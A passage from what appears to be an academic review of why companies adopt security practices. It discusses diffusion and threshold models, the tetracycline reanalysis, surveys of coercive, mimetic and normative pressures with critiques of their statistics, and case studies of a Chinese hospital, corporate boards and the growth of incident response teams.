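Suppose instead that a law requires the practice and that each year inspectors reach the same fraction of the companies that have not yet complied. The hazard is then a constant, c, and F(t) = 1 − e^(−ct). The curve is steepest at the start, when the most companies are left to inspect, and then flattens, so it is not S-shaped.

In a third industry, companies ignore what the others do, and no law requires the safeguard. It costs $62,500 a year when it first goes on sale, and the price falls by $4,000 every year. Its value varies across companies, following a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of $40,000 a year and a standard deviation of $15,000. Each company adopts as soon as the price drops below the safeguard's value to that company. At first only a few companies at the top of the distribution find it worthwhile. Most adopt as the price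 falls through the middle, and the few with little to protect adopt last.

| Companies out of 20 that have adopted by | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Falling price, no imitation | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Law with steady inspection (c = 0.168) | 3 | 8 | 13 | 16 |

Rounded to the nearest company, imitation and a falling price produce the same adoption numbers. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out more generally that when a price falls steadily and the amount buyers are willing to pay is normally distributed, the adoption curve is the cumulative normal distribution, which is S-shaped. Someone who fitted the Bass model to the falling-price industry would get a positive q, the model's imitation coefficient, and might conclude that companies were copying one another.

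An adoption curve that isn't S-shaped is better evidence than one that is, because it suggests a strong outside push at the start. But an S-shaped curve doesn't rule out a law as the cause. A law with steady inspection also produces a slow start if companies need time to find the money for a safeguard and then install it. So does a law that applies to a few large companies first and to smaller ones later.

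The first few years of a curve are the least informative. In the imitation example, the running total is about 1, 2 and 3 after the first three years, which looks like a straight line. With so few companies, chance alone could change the count by one or two.

### The tetracycline study

The standard evidence for diffusion through personal influence came from *Medical Innovation* (1966), in which James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors in four small Illinois cities in the 1950s. They used prescription data to find when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug, and asked doctors which colleagues they talked to about medicine or went to for advice. They concluded that adoption passed from doctor to doctor. For decades other researchers used the data to argue about how doctors influenced one another, mostly assuming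 that they did.

Van den Bulte and Lilien thought this unlikely, given the drug's history. Tetracycline was a slightly better version of antibiotics doctors already used, with fewer side effects and at the same price, so a doctor had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion. Lederle, the first company to sell it, budgeted for an average of two mailings a week to every physician in the United States during the first year, on top of advertising and sales visits.

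They counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three magazines that doctors read widely, and assumed that the effect of each month's advertising faded by a quarter every month afterwards. Then they estimated the adoption hazard of 121 of the doctors over 17 months, using four measures of each doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug. Some measures used direct ties between doctors, and others used structural equivalence (shared ties to third parties).

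In models without advertising, all four measures predicted adoption, and a doctor with the greatest exposure had two to three times the odds of adopting in a given month as a doctor with none. When advertising was included, none of the four effects was statistically significant and two were negative. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption in every model that included it, and a model with advertising but no influence from colleagues fitted the data about as well as models with both.

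The reanalysis undermines the earlier evidence for contagion but doesn't prove that there was none. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so its estimated effect would include the effects of anything else that grew at the same pace. It was also closely correlated, at about 0.7 to 0.8, with the measures of exposure to colleagues, which makes their effects hard to separate. When asked what first influenced them, 57 percent of the doctors named salesmen and 7 percent named colleagues, but they most often named colleagues as their final source of information before adopting. That fits Rogers's view that mass media and other impersonal channels make people aware of an innovation, while people like themselves do more to persuade them.

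*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) controlled for marketing and still found contagion in doctors' adoption of a new drug. The amount depended on how much the earlier adopters used the drug and on whether the doctors they influenced thought of themselves as opinion leaders. A follow-up, as summarized by the marketing research institute MSI, found evidence of both social pressure and learning about the drug's risks and benefits. Van den Bulte co-wrote both the reanalysis and the newer work, so a prejudice against contagion is unlikely to explain the difference.

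Software vendors and consultants are the likeliest equivalent of Lederle for security practices. They tend to advertise more after a widely reported attack, which is also when companies hear that their peers are buying. A study that counts earlier adopters without measuring this sales effort could mistake its effect for peer influence, as happened with tetracycline.

### When one company can stop the spread

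In the Bass model, every company responds to earlier adopters in the same way. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed instead that people have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before they will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to Korean villagers deciding whether to use birth control.

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies are each deciding whether to require a stronger kind of login. Each has a threshold, the number of other companies that must adopt before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one company at each. The company with threshold 0 adopts first, the company with threshold 1 sees one adopter and follows, and so on until all 100 have adopted.

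If a single company's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the company with threshold 0 still adopts, but no other company is willing to act after seeing only one adopter, so the total stays at one. The two industries are almost identical, yet every company adopts the practice in the first and only one does in the second. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A regulator who saw 99 companies without the stronger login might decide that the industry was hostile to it, when persuading one more company would be enough to lead the rest to adopt it.

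Companies do not follow thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with some randomness, so that a member is likely, but not certain, to act once enough others have. They also let members drop out. In one version, a company with a threshold of 2 that sees one adopter has about a 45 percent chance of adopting in any period. Two such companies are unlikely to hold out for long, so the gap that stopped the spread seldom lasts. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individual behavior made group behavior easier to predict, and that it could set off a cascade in groups where nobody was ready to go first.

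Their result suggests that one company is unlikely to stop adoption permanently, but the warning about judging an industry by its current total still holds. The model also assumes that every member can see what all the others have done. Companies often know about the security practices of only a few partners and competitors, and for them a threshold of 2 means two adopters among those few.

Other practices stall because opponents fight them. Schneiberg (2013), in *Movements as Political Conditions for Diffusion*, studied cooperatives, businesses owned by their customers or producers, in the early twentieth-century United States. Corporations attacked them with boycotts, hostile regulation and publicity. Where the Grange, a farmers' movement that defended cooperatives, was strong, the growth of cooperatives in one state spread to others, but where it was weak or absent, there was little or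 no such effect. In an industry where powerful companies oppose a practice, low adoption may reflect their opposition more than a lack of interest.

### Why early and late adopters may differ

DiMaggio and Powell's idea that the motive for adopting a practice changes as it spreads could draw on a study of American cities by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, also published in 1983. The study gave institutional isomorphism and diffusion of innovations a shared explanation. Around 1900, politicians in most American cities handed out city jobs to their supporters. Over the following decades, cities replaced this system with a civil service, in which applicants typically took examinations and officials could no longer dismiss staff for political reasons.

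Tolbert and Zucker found that civil service reform spread quickly among cities where the state required it and gradually elsewhere. In those other cities, the reasons for adopting it seemed to change. In the early years, traits such as a city's size and the makeup of its population predicted whether it would adopt, but they had little to do with later adoption. They concluded that early adopters had been trying to solve their own problems, while later ones adopted a civil service because people had come to expect a proper city to have one.

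If this two-stage account holds for security, the first companies to adopt a practice will be those with the most to gain from it, and later adopters will be a mix of companies with more and less to gain. Early adoption would reflect costs and benefits, and later adoption would reflect institutional pressure. Studies of who adopts a practice could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the years they cover.

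But traits can stop predicting adoption without any change in motive. Suppose that large cities gain most from a civil service and adopt it first. Once most of them have it, the remaining cities are more alike in size, so size is a weaker predictor of which will adopt next. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that late adopters sought legitimacy because the traits they measured stopped predicting adoption, but those cities may also have had practical reasons that nobody measured.

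Later studies found some of these causes. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (Ruhil, 2003) found that features of a city and its state, such as the city's size, region, election rules and share of foreign-born residents, largely determined when and where reform occurred in 252 cities between 1900 and 1940. In *Civil Service Adoption in America*, Anzia and Trounstine (2024) used data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and found that those whose firefighters had organized early were significantly more likely to adopt a civil service in the first decades of the century. Firefighters wanted protection from politicians who could dismiss them. They also point out that from 1940 federal law required state and local governments to hire on merit for staff who administered certain federal funds, so many late adopters were probably complying with the law.

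The two-stage account remains plausible for some practices, and these studies don't show that legitimacy was unimportant. But a test of the account in corporate security would need to measure how much each company gains from a practice over the whole period, and identify who inside the company wants it. A security manager has a personal interest in rules that protect the security team's budget, much as firefighters did in rules that protected their jobs.

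### How practices end

A cumulative curve never falls, because it still counts companies that have given the practice up. Rogers calls giving up a practice discontinuance, and says that people do it either because they are dissatisfied or because they find something better. Suppose that in the imitation example, every company drops the practice five years after adopting it. After ten years, 16 companies have adopted it, but only about 10 still use it. After fifteen years, 19 have adopted it and 3 still use it. The cumulative curve keeps its S shape even though most of the companies have dropped the practice.

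Abandonment can spread as adoption does. Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, studied American radio stations that gave up a programming strategy. He argued that managers could not tell how well their current strategy or any alternative would do, so they looked at what other stations were doing. Stations were more likely to abandon the strategy when others in their social reference groups had done so, and shared corporate ownership helped spread the decision between stations in different markets. Greve acknowledged that competition can also drive organizations out of a strategy together.

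Eric Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) argued that researchers had assumed that practices spread because they help the organizations that adopt them. He accepted that this is often true, but only when managers know what they want and can judge for themselves how to get it. When they are unsure, they may copy one another, which he called a fad, or copy what consultants, business schools and the press recommend, which he called a fashion. Powerful outsiders such as the state may also impose a practice. Abrahamson thought that any of these could spread a useless practice or lead organizations to drop a useful one.

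Abrahamson's argument offers one reason why leading companies might give up a practice that still works. If they adopted it partly to stand apart from lesser companies, it loses its appeal once those companies have it too. This seems less likely for security practices than for management techniques, because a company gains little distinction from a safeguard nobody sees. With security practices, the greater risk may be that companies keep useless ones for too long. Managers rarely have to justify keeping a useless rule, but they will have to explain dropping one shortly before a break-in, even if it would have made no difference. Cities likewise seldom abolished the civil service once they had it, and their employees had good reason to defend it.

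## Surveys of security managers

Researchers cannot tell from an adoption curve why companies took up a practice, so many of them survey managers. In most of these surveys, managers use a scale, usually from one to seven, to rate how strongly they agree with statements, for example that competitors are spending heavily on security. The researchers combine several ratings into one score for each institutional pressure, and others into a score for the company's own security.

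A path model then links the scores through a set of regression equations, in which the outcome of one equation can be a cause in the next. Each link has a coefficient, which shows how much one score differs with another when the other causes are held constant. With a coefficient of 0.23, for example, a company whose pressure score is one standard deviation higher tends to have a security score 0.23 standard deviations higher. That would move an average company from the 50th to about the 59th percentile.

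### A survey of 241 companies

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and colleagues (2015) used this design in *Institutional pressures in security management* to study why some companies put more into security than others. A US data collection firm invited 1,477 managers from its panel of IT professionals, and 409 responded. The researchers excluded 117 whose job titles did not clearly mark them as middle or senior managers, and another 51 whose responses had many missing answers or might have come from the same organization as another response. This left 241 organizations, an effective response rate of 16.3 percent. All were for-profit companies, about a third in information technology and a fifth in financial services.

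| Score | What the managers rated |
|---|---|
| Mimetic pressure | Whether competitors invest heavily in security and make it a top priority |
| Coercive pressure | Whether business partners require security standards, and whether regulation matters and carries severe penalties |
| Normative pressure | Whether business partners invest heavily in security, and whether the company takes part in professional security bodies, follows security publications and attends conferences |
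| Internal needs assessment | How much weight the company gives to various reasons for security spending, and how thoroughly it analyzes its risks |
| Investment in security | Whether the company has technical safeguards, qualified security staff and employees who understand their part in security |

The investment score reflects what a manager thinks the company has, including whether most employees "consider security to be part of their everyday responsibilities". It does not include any amounts of money.

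With M, C and N for mimetic, coercive and normative pressure, A for needs assessment and T for the company's general IT capability, the estimated model is

investment = 0.07M + 0.23C + 0.21N + 0.27A + 0.27T

A = 0.26C + 0.61N

The first equation also included company size and whether the company was in finance, both with coefficients close to zero. All the coefficients shown are statistically significant except the one for mimetic pressure. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the total effect of each pressure, including the part that passes through the needs assessment. The total is 0.21 + 0.61 × 0.27, or about 0.37, for normative pressure and 0.23 + 0.26 × 0.27, or about 0.30, for coercive pressure. In this model, nearly half of the effect of normative pressure comes from getting companies to assess their own needs.

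The 0.61 is by far the largest coefficient for any pressure. Cavusoglu and colleagues interpret it to mean that conferences, publications and partners teach managers why security matters and how to assess risk, and that managers then use this knowledge to argue for spending. On this interpretation, companies do not simply copy what their profession recommends, and an S-curve produced by professional influence could include many companies that had thought carefully about what they needed.

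A less interesting explanation is that a conscientious security manager will read security publications, go to conferences and carry out a thorough risk analysis whether or not anyone is pressing for it. Three of the six normative statements describe things the company does for itself, such as following security publications "diligently". The correlations fit this explanation. The risk analysis score correlates at 0.77 with the score for these activities and at only 0.58 with partners' perceived investment, the part of the normative score that lies outside the company.

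Cavusoglu and colleagues also split the investment score into its three parts. Coercive pressure had its clearest effect on technical safeguards (0.31) and a weaker one on qualified staff (0.18), but no significant effect on employees' awareness. Normative pressure had a significant direct effect only on awareness (0.31). They suggest that laws and partners' demands mostly concern technology and standards. The pattern may also be a sign of decoupling, since an auditor can check that a firewall exists more easily than that staff care about security.

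### What other surveys found

Coercive pressure also matters in most other surveys. Gallagher, Zhang and Gallagher (2019), in *Antecedents of Information Security Activities*, looked at how fully organizations had absorbed activities such as documenting policies and monitoring for breaches. Legal, governmental and parent-company requirements had the greatest positive influence, normative pressure had a smaller one, and mimetic pressure had no significant effect. They also tested two of Rogers's attributes of innovations, compatibility and complexity. Organizations absorbed security activities more fully when these seemed compatible with existing practices and less fully when they seemed complex. This suggests that a regulator could get companies to absorb a requirement more fully by making it easier to fit into their routines, even without raising the penalty.

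Kam, Mattson and Goel (2019) surveyed 420 managers and professionals in banking, healthcare, retail and higher education for *A Cross Industry Study of Institutional Pressures on Organizational Effort to Raise Information Security Awareness*. They asked about formal rules, informal norms and shared beliefs, which correspond loosely to coercive, normative and mimetic pressure. Formal rules were most strongly linked to how much effort employees thought their organization put into security awareness.

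| | Coercive | Mimetic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues: investment in security | 0.23 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Gallagher and colleagues: absorbing security activities | Strongest | Not significant | Weaker |
| Kam and colleagues: effort to raise awareness | 0.48 | 0.19 (shared beliefs) | 0.11 |

Kam and colleagues expected all three influences to be stronger in industries where people feared greater penalties for not conforming. Banking and healthcare employees did expect greater penalties than those in retail and higher education, but only informal norms had a significantly stronger effect in those two industries, by 0.26 in banking and 0.35 in healthcare. The effect of formal rules did not differ significantly between industries, which is odd if fear of penalties is the explanation, since formal rules are the ones that carry fines.

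The 420 respondents also came from only eight to ten organizations in each industry, which the researchers reached through personal contacts, alumni networks and part-time business students. Colleagues at one bank share an employer and a regulator, so their answers are not independent evidence about banking. A few unusual organizations could account for a difference between industries.

*Investigating the Impact of Institutional Pressures on Information Security Compliance in Organizations* (AlKalbani, Deng and colleagues, 2016) is based on responses from 294 employees of public organizations in Oman. All three pressures were positively linked with compliance, and these links were stronger than most of those in the other surveys. Social pressure, the study's version of normative pressure, had no significant link with senior managers' commitment to compliance.

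AlKalbani and colleagues measured mimetic pressure by the perceived benefits of security, not by copying, so their survey doesn't necessarily contradict the weak results for mimetic pressure. They argued that organizations imitate one another because they see those benefits, but an employee may think security is beneficial without having looked at any other organization. The score is closer to what Rogers calls relative advantage. A strong link between perceived benefits and compliance is at least as good evidence that companies adopt security practices because they expect them to work as it is that they imitate one another.

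Economic reasons and institutional pressure can also act together. Hsu, Lee and Straub (2012), in *Institutional Influences on Information Systems Security Innovations*, surveyed 140 Korean organizations in two stages and distinguished between adopting security management and assimilating it. They proposed that economic considerations change how strongly pressure leads an organization to adopt, and that its capabilities change how far it assimilates what it has adopted. All six economic and capability factors they tested had significant effects. If they are right, an average effect of pressure, such as 0.23, can hide large differences between companies. For example, two suppliers might both get a certificate because their customers demand it, but only the one with capable staff might change how it works.

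Researchers still use this kind of survey. *Determinants of cybersecurity investment in ASEAN organizations* (2025) surveys 317 security and IT executives in Southeast Asia and uses a similar model to relate investment to risk management practices and other factors.

### Whether surveys can tell the pressures apart

Mizruchi and Fein examined 26 studies and objected that a measure of one pressure often fits another just as well. Security researchers have the same difficulty, and they disagree about PCI DSS much as organization theorists disagree about ISO certification. Cavusoglu and colleagues list it as a source of coercive pressure, as do Arroyabe, Arranz and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating Cybersecurity*. But Kam and colleagues use it as an example of a norm that online retailers feel obliged to follow.

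Mimetic and normative pressure overlap in the questionnaire that Cavusoglu and colleagues used. For mimetic pressure, managers rated whether their competitors had "made large investments in security". For one part of normative pressure, they rated a nearly identical statement about their business partners. The correlation between the two scores is 0.70, slightly higher than the 0.68 correlation between partners' investment and the company's exposure to professional advice, which is the other part of normative pressure.

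The researchers did check that managers answered the two sets of questions differently. Answers about competitors were much more closely related to one another than to answers about partners, and vice versa. This shows that managers distinguish competitors from partners, but not that competitors influence a company through copying and partners through norms. DiMaggio and Powell traced normative pressure to the professions, and a company that spends more on security because its partners do could be copying them.

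The classification affects the results because a regression has trouble dividing the credit between two closely related causes. On their own, competitors' and partners' perceived investment have correlations of 0.57 and 0.66 with employees' awareness of security. A regression with only these two causes would give them the coefficients

competitors: (0.57 − 0.66 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.21

partners: (0.66 − 0.57 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.51

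The correlations differ by only 0.09, but the coefficients differ by 0.30. Something similar probably happens in the full model, where mimetic pressure has a coefficient of 0.07 even though its correlations with the three parts of the investment score are about 0.5 or more. Cavusoglu and colleagues tested for excessive overlap among the causes and found it below the usual cut-off. Still, if they had counted partners' investment as mimetic, they might well have concluded that copying matters.

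Even with their classification, the difference between the pressures is uncertain. Dividing each coefficient by its t-value gives its standard error, about 0.07 for mimetic pressure and 0.11 for normative pressure. The gap between the two coefficients is 0.14, roughly one standard error of the difference. Although only one coefficient is significant, the survey can't establish that professional norms have a larger direct effect on investment than competitors do.

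The normative coefficient is borderline, with a t-value of 1.86. Cavusoglu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and require a t-value of about 1.65, on the grounds that all their hypotheses predicted positive effects. That is a legitimate choice, but the direct effect of normative pressure on investment would not have been significant under the more common two-tailed test, which requires about 1.96. The results for coercive pressure and for the 0.61 link are significant under either test.

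### One manager's answers

A larger problem is that one person rates both the pressures and the company's security. A manager who thinks security is important may give everything a high rating, and one with little interest may give everything a middling one. The two sets of ratings would then be correlated even if the pressures had no effect on security.

The correlations in the survey by Cavusoglu and colleagues are suspiciously high. The fifteen correlations between the five measures of pressure and the three parts of the investment score all lie between 0.49 and 0.73. Heugens and Lander found average correlations of 0.10 or less between the pressures and isomorphism. The comparison is rough, because they pooled studies of many practices and measured the outcome differently. But conformity would have to be exceptionally strong in security to explain such a large gap.

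The results for industry and size raise a similar concern. A manager's outlook can affect a rating of competitors' spending, but it can hardly affect the number of employees. In the path model, financial companies had almost the same investment scores as others, and large companies almost the same as small ones. Cavusoglu and colleagues took this as a sign that their theory explains security better than industry or size does. But banks and large companies would be expected to have more qualified security staff than small firms, and the lack of such a difference raises the question of whether managers were grading their companies against different standards. A manager at a small firm may strongly agree that it has suitable staff because it has one good person.

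Cavusoglu and colleagues anticipated the problem of shared bias and promised managers anonymity, which reduces the temptation to make the company look good. They also ran Harman's test, which looks for a single factor behind most of the overlap among the ratings, and found no such factor. But the test is lenient. If a manager's general outlook accounted for a third of the variation in every rating, the data would pass the test, yet any two ratings would have a correlation of about 0.33 even with no real effect. In a stricter check, they added a factor for the survey method to their model, and its effects were not significant. That makes it less likely that bias explains everything, but the method factor comes from the same managers' ratings, so it can't show whether those ratings are accurate.

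They also acknowledged some remaining limitations. Managers who worry about security may have been more likely to take part, which could make the links look stronger than they are. A single manager doesn't know everything about a company, and employees outside the IT department might have been better placed to answer questions about employees' awareness.

A one-time survey also cannot show whether perceived pressure led to security investment or the reverse. Companies that already spend heavily on security can afford to send staff to conferences, where they learn what partners and regulators expect, so investment could increase the perceived pressure. This doubt perhaps applies least to the result for coercive pressure, since hiring security staff doesn't create laws. But the managers rated the importance of regulation and the severity of its penalties, and new security staff may well change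 a manager's mind about both.

### Asking what prompted a change

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) avoids some of these problems. It follows the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year, so researchers can check whether those that report a pressure in one year change their practices in the next. DSIT, the ministry responsible, carried out the fifth round by telephone and online between June and August 2025, using a random sample rather than a commercial panel.

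Respondents also report whether their organization reviewed or changed its security policies because of something that happened elsewhere in its sector. Arroyabe and colleagues analysed the first two survey rounds, which covered 1,741 organizations in 2021 and 1,061 in 2022.

| Share of organizations reporting that | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| They reviewed or changed policies after an incident at another organization in their sector | 17.5% | 18.9% |
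| They reviewed or changed policies because another organization in their sector took similar measures | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| IT or security consultants influenced their security actions | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Insurers did | 28.2% | 37.3% |
| Regulators did | 24.1% | 25.4% |
| Customers did | 15.3% | 26.3% |

About one organization in eight said it had reacted to a peer's security measures, and more said they had reacted to a security incident at a peer. Reactions to incidents are hard to count as imitation, because an organization that tightens its defenses after a break-in at a competitor may be responding to the same attackers, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it rains.

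The one-in-eight figure could overstate copying, because an organization that reviewed its policies and left them unchanged would also have said yes. It could also understate copying because, as Björck noted, people find it hard to notice influences they take for granted. A manager who adopts the NIST framework because every serious company has a framework may not think of this as a response to any particular company. The small but steady figure is therefore best understood as the share of organizations that knowingly respond to a peer's example in a given year. Even at 12 percent a year, most of a sector could respond within ten years if it were not always the same organizations.

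The share that named consultants nearly doubled in a year, while the share that named regulators hardly changed. Some of the increase may come from a change in who took part, since the second round had about 40 percent fewer organizations and those that stayed may have been more interested in security. Still, consultants were the most common of the six influences the survey asked about in 2022.

Arroyabe and colleagues summed the six influences into one index, which mixes coercive, normative and mimetic pressure. Listing the influences separately wouldn't fully distinguish these pressures, because a consultant can tell a client what the law requires, what the profession recommends or what the client's competitors have bought. Researchers would also need to ask respondents what the consultant said.

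## Case studies and histories of the security profession

Case studies and histories follow single organizations and the security profession over years, so they can show how the pressures that managers rate in surveys work in practice.

### A multinational and a hospital

Cooke, Hu and Hart (2007), in *The role of external and internal influences on information systems security*, studied a multinational company under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act makes managers of listed companies accountable for the controls behind their financial reports. Because computer systems produce those reports, the act also gave auditors a reason to ask who could get into the systems.

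All three institutional pressures affected the company, but Cooke and colleagues had difficulty distinguishing normative from mimetic influence. Survey researchers have the same trouble, and this case suggests that better survey questions would not entirely solve it. If a security manager hears at a conference what another firm does and then does the same, the manager has both copied a peer and followed the profession.

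Two staff expectations worked against the company's security program. Staff took for granted that they could work from anywhere, and they expected any new company initiative, especially one involving computers, to make work more efficient. Security rules tend to disappoint both expectations. Institutional theory usually contrasts efficiency with legitimacy, but here efficiency was part of what people expected of a proper company project, whether or not anyone had measured it.

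The effort seemed to depend on top managers championing it. That was a change, since *The Role of External Influences on Organizational Information Security Practices* (2006), an earlier report on the case, had noted that top management gave security technology and policy low priority. The law may therefore have worked partly by giving senior people a personal reason to care. Braganza and Hackney's *Diffusing Management Information for Legal Compliance* examines how three global organizations implemented the same law. It also lists directives from senior authorities among the main drivers, along with subsidies of money and other resources.

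A multinational also has to follow the rules of more than one state. Chen, Vester and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting to coercive forces* how foreign companies comply with China's data protection rules by keeping data in the country, running two sets of IT infrastructure and reorganizing their administration. These strategies satisfy the rules but make it harder to run the company as one operation. Pressure to resemble other firms in China can thus make a company's Chinese branch less like its other branches.

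The fullest account of how one organization responds to security rules is *Understanding Organisational Responses to Regulative Pressures in Information Security Management*, a study of a state-owned hospital with about 1,200 staff in Xi'an, China. Hou, Gao and Nicholson visited the hospital four times in 2011 and early 2012, interviewed 19 people, from nurses to the chief information systems officer, and spent weeks watching how staff dealt with security problems. They classified the hospital's behavior using Oliver's five responses to institutional pressure, which range from acquiescence to manipulation.

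For years the hospital ignored national policies requiring it to write a security strategy, because it was busy building its computer systems. In September 2008 the provincial health bureau repeated the requirement in a decree and added a timetable of inspections. The hospital then wrote a strategy. Its chief information systems officer explained that managers did not want to become "the bad example" for other hospitals. The inspections were a form of coercion, but he was worried about the opinion of peers.

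The same decree required security training. Six months before the inspection, the hospital organized a few simple lectures, and most of the people who attended were from its computer center. Doctors and nurses said they were too busy, and top managers did not take part. Soon afterwards, a staff member brought in a virus on a memory stick, causing a system failure. She told the researchers that she knew nothing about computer viruses. At the end of 2011, after more incidents, the hospital redesigned the training with help from outside specialists.

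Hou and colleagues explain this variety by two things: how useful the hospital thought a requirement was, and how strictly the government enforced it.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement seemed unhelpful** | Defiance: the hospital ignored a national standard that it found too complex | Avoidance: it gave token lectures before an inspection |
| **Requirement seemed useful** | Compromise: it copied the parts of laws that suited it into its security policy | Acquiescence: it organized proper training after the virus |

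The scheme is sensible, but some of the hospital's behavior doesn't fit it. The hospital installed firewalls and antivirus software as the rules required, whether or not they were enforced, where the table predicts compromise. It also wrote a security strategy despite having considered one a low priority, where the table predicts avoidance. The avoidance prediction might still hold if the strategy was written but not followed in practice. The hospital took its stated security goals from an article of a 1994 government decree, as an organization might if it mainly wanted something to show an inspector.

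It is also hard to credit inspections alone for the hospital's regular security checks, which began in September 2008, the month of the decree, when break-ins were becoming more common across China. The training gives clearer evidence, since the inspection led only to lectures, while real incidents led to a program that the hospital took seriously. This suggests that an organization can learn more from its own accidents than from a regulator, though accidents usually do more harm.

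### Boards that copy good practice

Decoupling usually suggests that the people doing it are at least partly aware of it. The hospital's managers knew that their lectures were symbolic. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, describes company directors who did not realize that their oversight of security was only for show.

The researchers interviewed 20 directors, only five of whom had worked in security, along with 11 executives in charge of security and seven senior consultants who advise boards. The directors considered security one of the most serious risks their companies faced, and many worried that their company would be the next in the news. They were unsure how to oversee security, so they looked to regulators, other boards and professional bodies, as institutional theory predicts. Most arrived at the same routine, in which the chief information security officer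 (CISO) reports to the board a few times a year and the directors ask questions.

The routine could be useful when directors knew the subject. One asked for an independent review because he did not know what there was to worry about. The company's CISO admitted that without this push the security team would not have commissioned the review or started measuring its progress properly. In other companies, directors without expertise asked "How are we doing?", or whether an attack they had read about could happen to them. Some used lists of questions from professional groups that they did not fully understand. A list can supply a good opening question, but the director then has to judge the answer and think of the next one.

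Such boards often relied on the CISO to teach them what to look for. CISOs explained what a good program looks like and what level of protection the company should aim for, and one gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. One director without expertise arranged to meet the security executives every two months. The director found the meetings overwhelming, and the company's chief information officer described them as three to four hours of training. The study calls this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision.

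Most directors without expertise thought their general experience was enough. The researchers coded each person's view and left out those who did not give one.

| People who answered yes | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect the questions directors ask? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Does effective oversight require expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

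They also disagreed about whether CISOs filter their reports to look better. Four of the five expert directors and 12 of 16 executives and consultants thought this was a concern, but only a minority of the other directors did. The researchers then asked 33 more CISOs what share of CISOs in general filter their reports for their own or their superiors' benefit, and the median answer was 40 percent.

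A weakness of these results is that people with security expertise have a professional interest in saying that boards need it, while directors without it have an interest in saying that they don't. The study acknowledges this. It also does not measure whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer break-ins, so the view that a board's oversight lacks substance rests largely on the judgment of experts.

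The more convincing evidence comes from people who had little to gain from what they said. One CISO, with no obvious motive for doing so, credited a demanding director with improving the program. Another said a former boss had told him or her to paint performance "in the best possible light". In one interview, a director who had invited the company's CISO to take part was asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight. The director said, "I don't see how it would," and the CISO immediately disagreed.

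This is a form of the means-ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described. Regulators' usual remedy, a greater threat of lawsuits, may not help, because it gives directors no reason to change if they already believe they are doing the job well. The researchers point instead to the shortage of expertise. In a random sample of 1,000 US listed companies, 14.7 percent disclosed a director with security or related experience, while all had a financial expert. The SEC proposed making companies disclose directors' security expertise, as they do for finance, but left this out of its final rule in 2023.

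### How the profession carries practices

The security routines that boards copy come partly from the profession's shared practice, much of which dates from November 2, 1988, when a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, brought much of the internet to a halt. Computer scientists stopped it by calling and emailing people they knew. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) uses documents and interviews with 17 early leaders to trace how this informal network became an organized field.

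On December 6, 1988, the US Defense Department announced a permanent response team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It took its first call that night. Several of the original staff had no security experience. One, Georgia Killcrece, was an administrative assistant who saw colleagues taking down callers' details and decided she could do it too. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

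Other countries soon set up teams on the same model, and each of the three pressures played a part. Australia had a reason that resembles coercion. Hackers were using its universities' computers to attack US government sites, and NASA, the US space agency, helped pay for the country's internet connection, so the universities had to avoid looking careless. Imitation was explicit in South Korea and Japan, which modeled their teams on CERT/CC. Much of the remaining influence came through personal ties. CERT/CC staff advised the founders of the Australian, Dutch and German teams, and one of them vouched for the German team when it applied to join the profession's international body. Talking to existing teams also helped the Australians write their policies, according to AusCERT (2017).

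Response teams also spread for a practical reason. Attacks often cross several countries, and a team is more useful when there are teams elsewhere to call. Each new team therefore adds to the value of the others, so their growth isn't good evidence of imitation for its own sake. The early teams' choice of staff is better evidence. A guide to starting a team, written in the late 1990s, rated willingness to follow procedures well above technical experience. Hiring on this basis should make it easy for a profession to spread a common way of working, including its mistakes.

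The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the international body, began in 1990 as a group of eleven teams and took its present name in 1992. A new team needed a nomination from an existing member and the votes of two-thirds of the steering committee. By 2017 an applicant needed two sponsors from among the members, according to slides by FIRST (2017). FIRST has these requirements because members share sensitive information and want to know whom they are trusting. As a result, every new team has had to convince an existing member that it works in an acceptable way.

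| | Member teams |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 11 |
| March 1993 | 21 |
| September 1996 | 59 |
| 2017 | 387, in 83 countries |
| End of 2025 | More than 820, in over 110 countries |

The early membership figures come from Slayton and Clarke, the 2017 figure from FIRST's slides, and the latest from SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). FIRST's membership grew by about a third a year up to 1996 and has grown by nine or ten percent a year since. Growth has not yet levelled off, as it would at the top of an S-curve. But nobody knows how many organizations could have a response team, and that number has surely risen with the internet, so the figures can't show what share has adopted the practice or how quickly the rest are adopting it.

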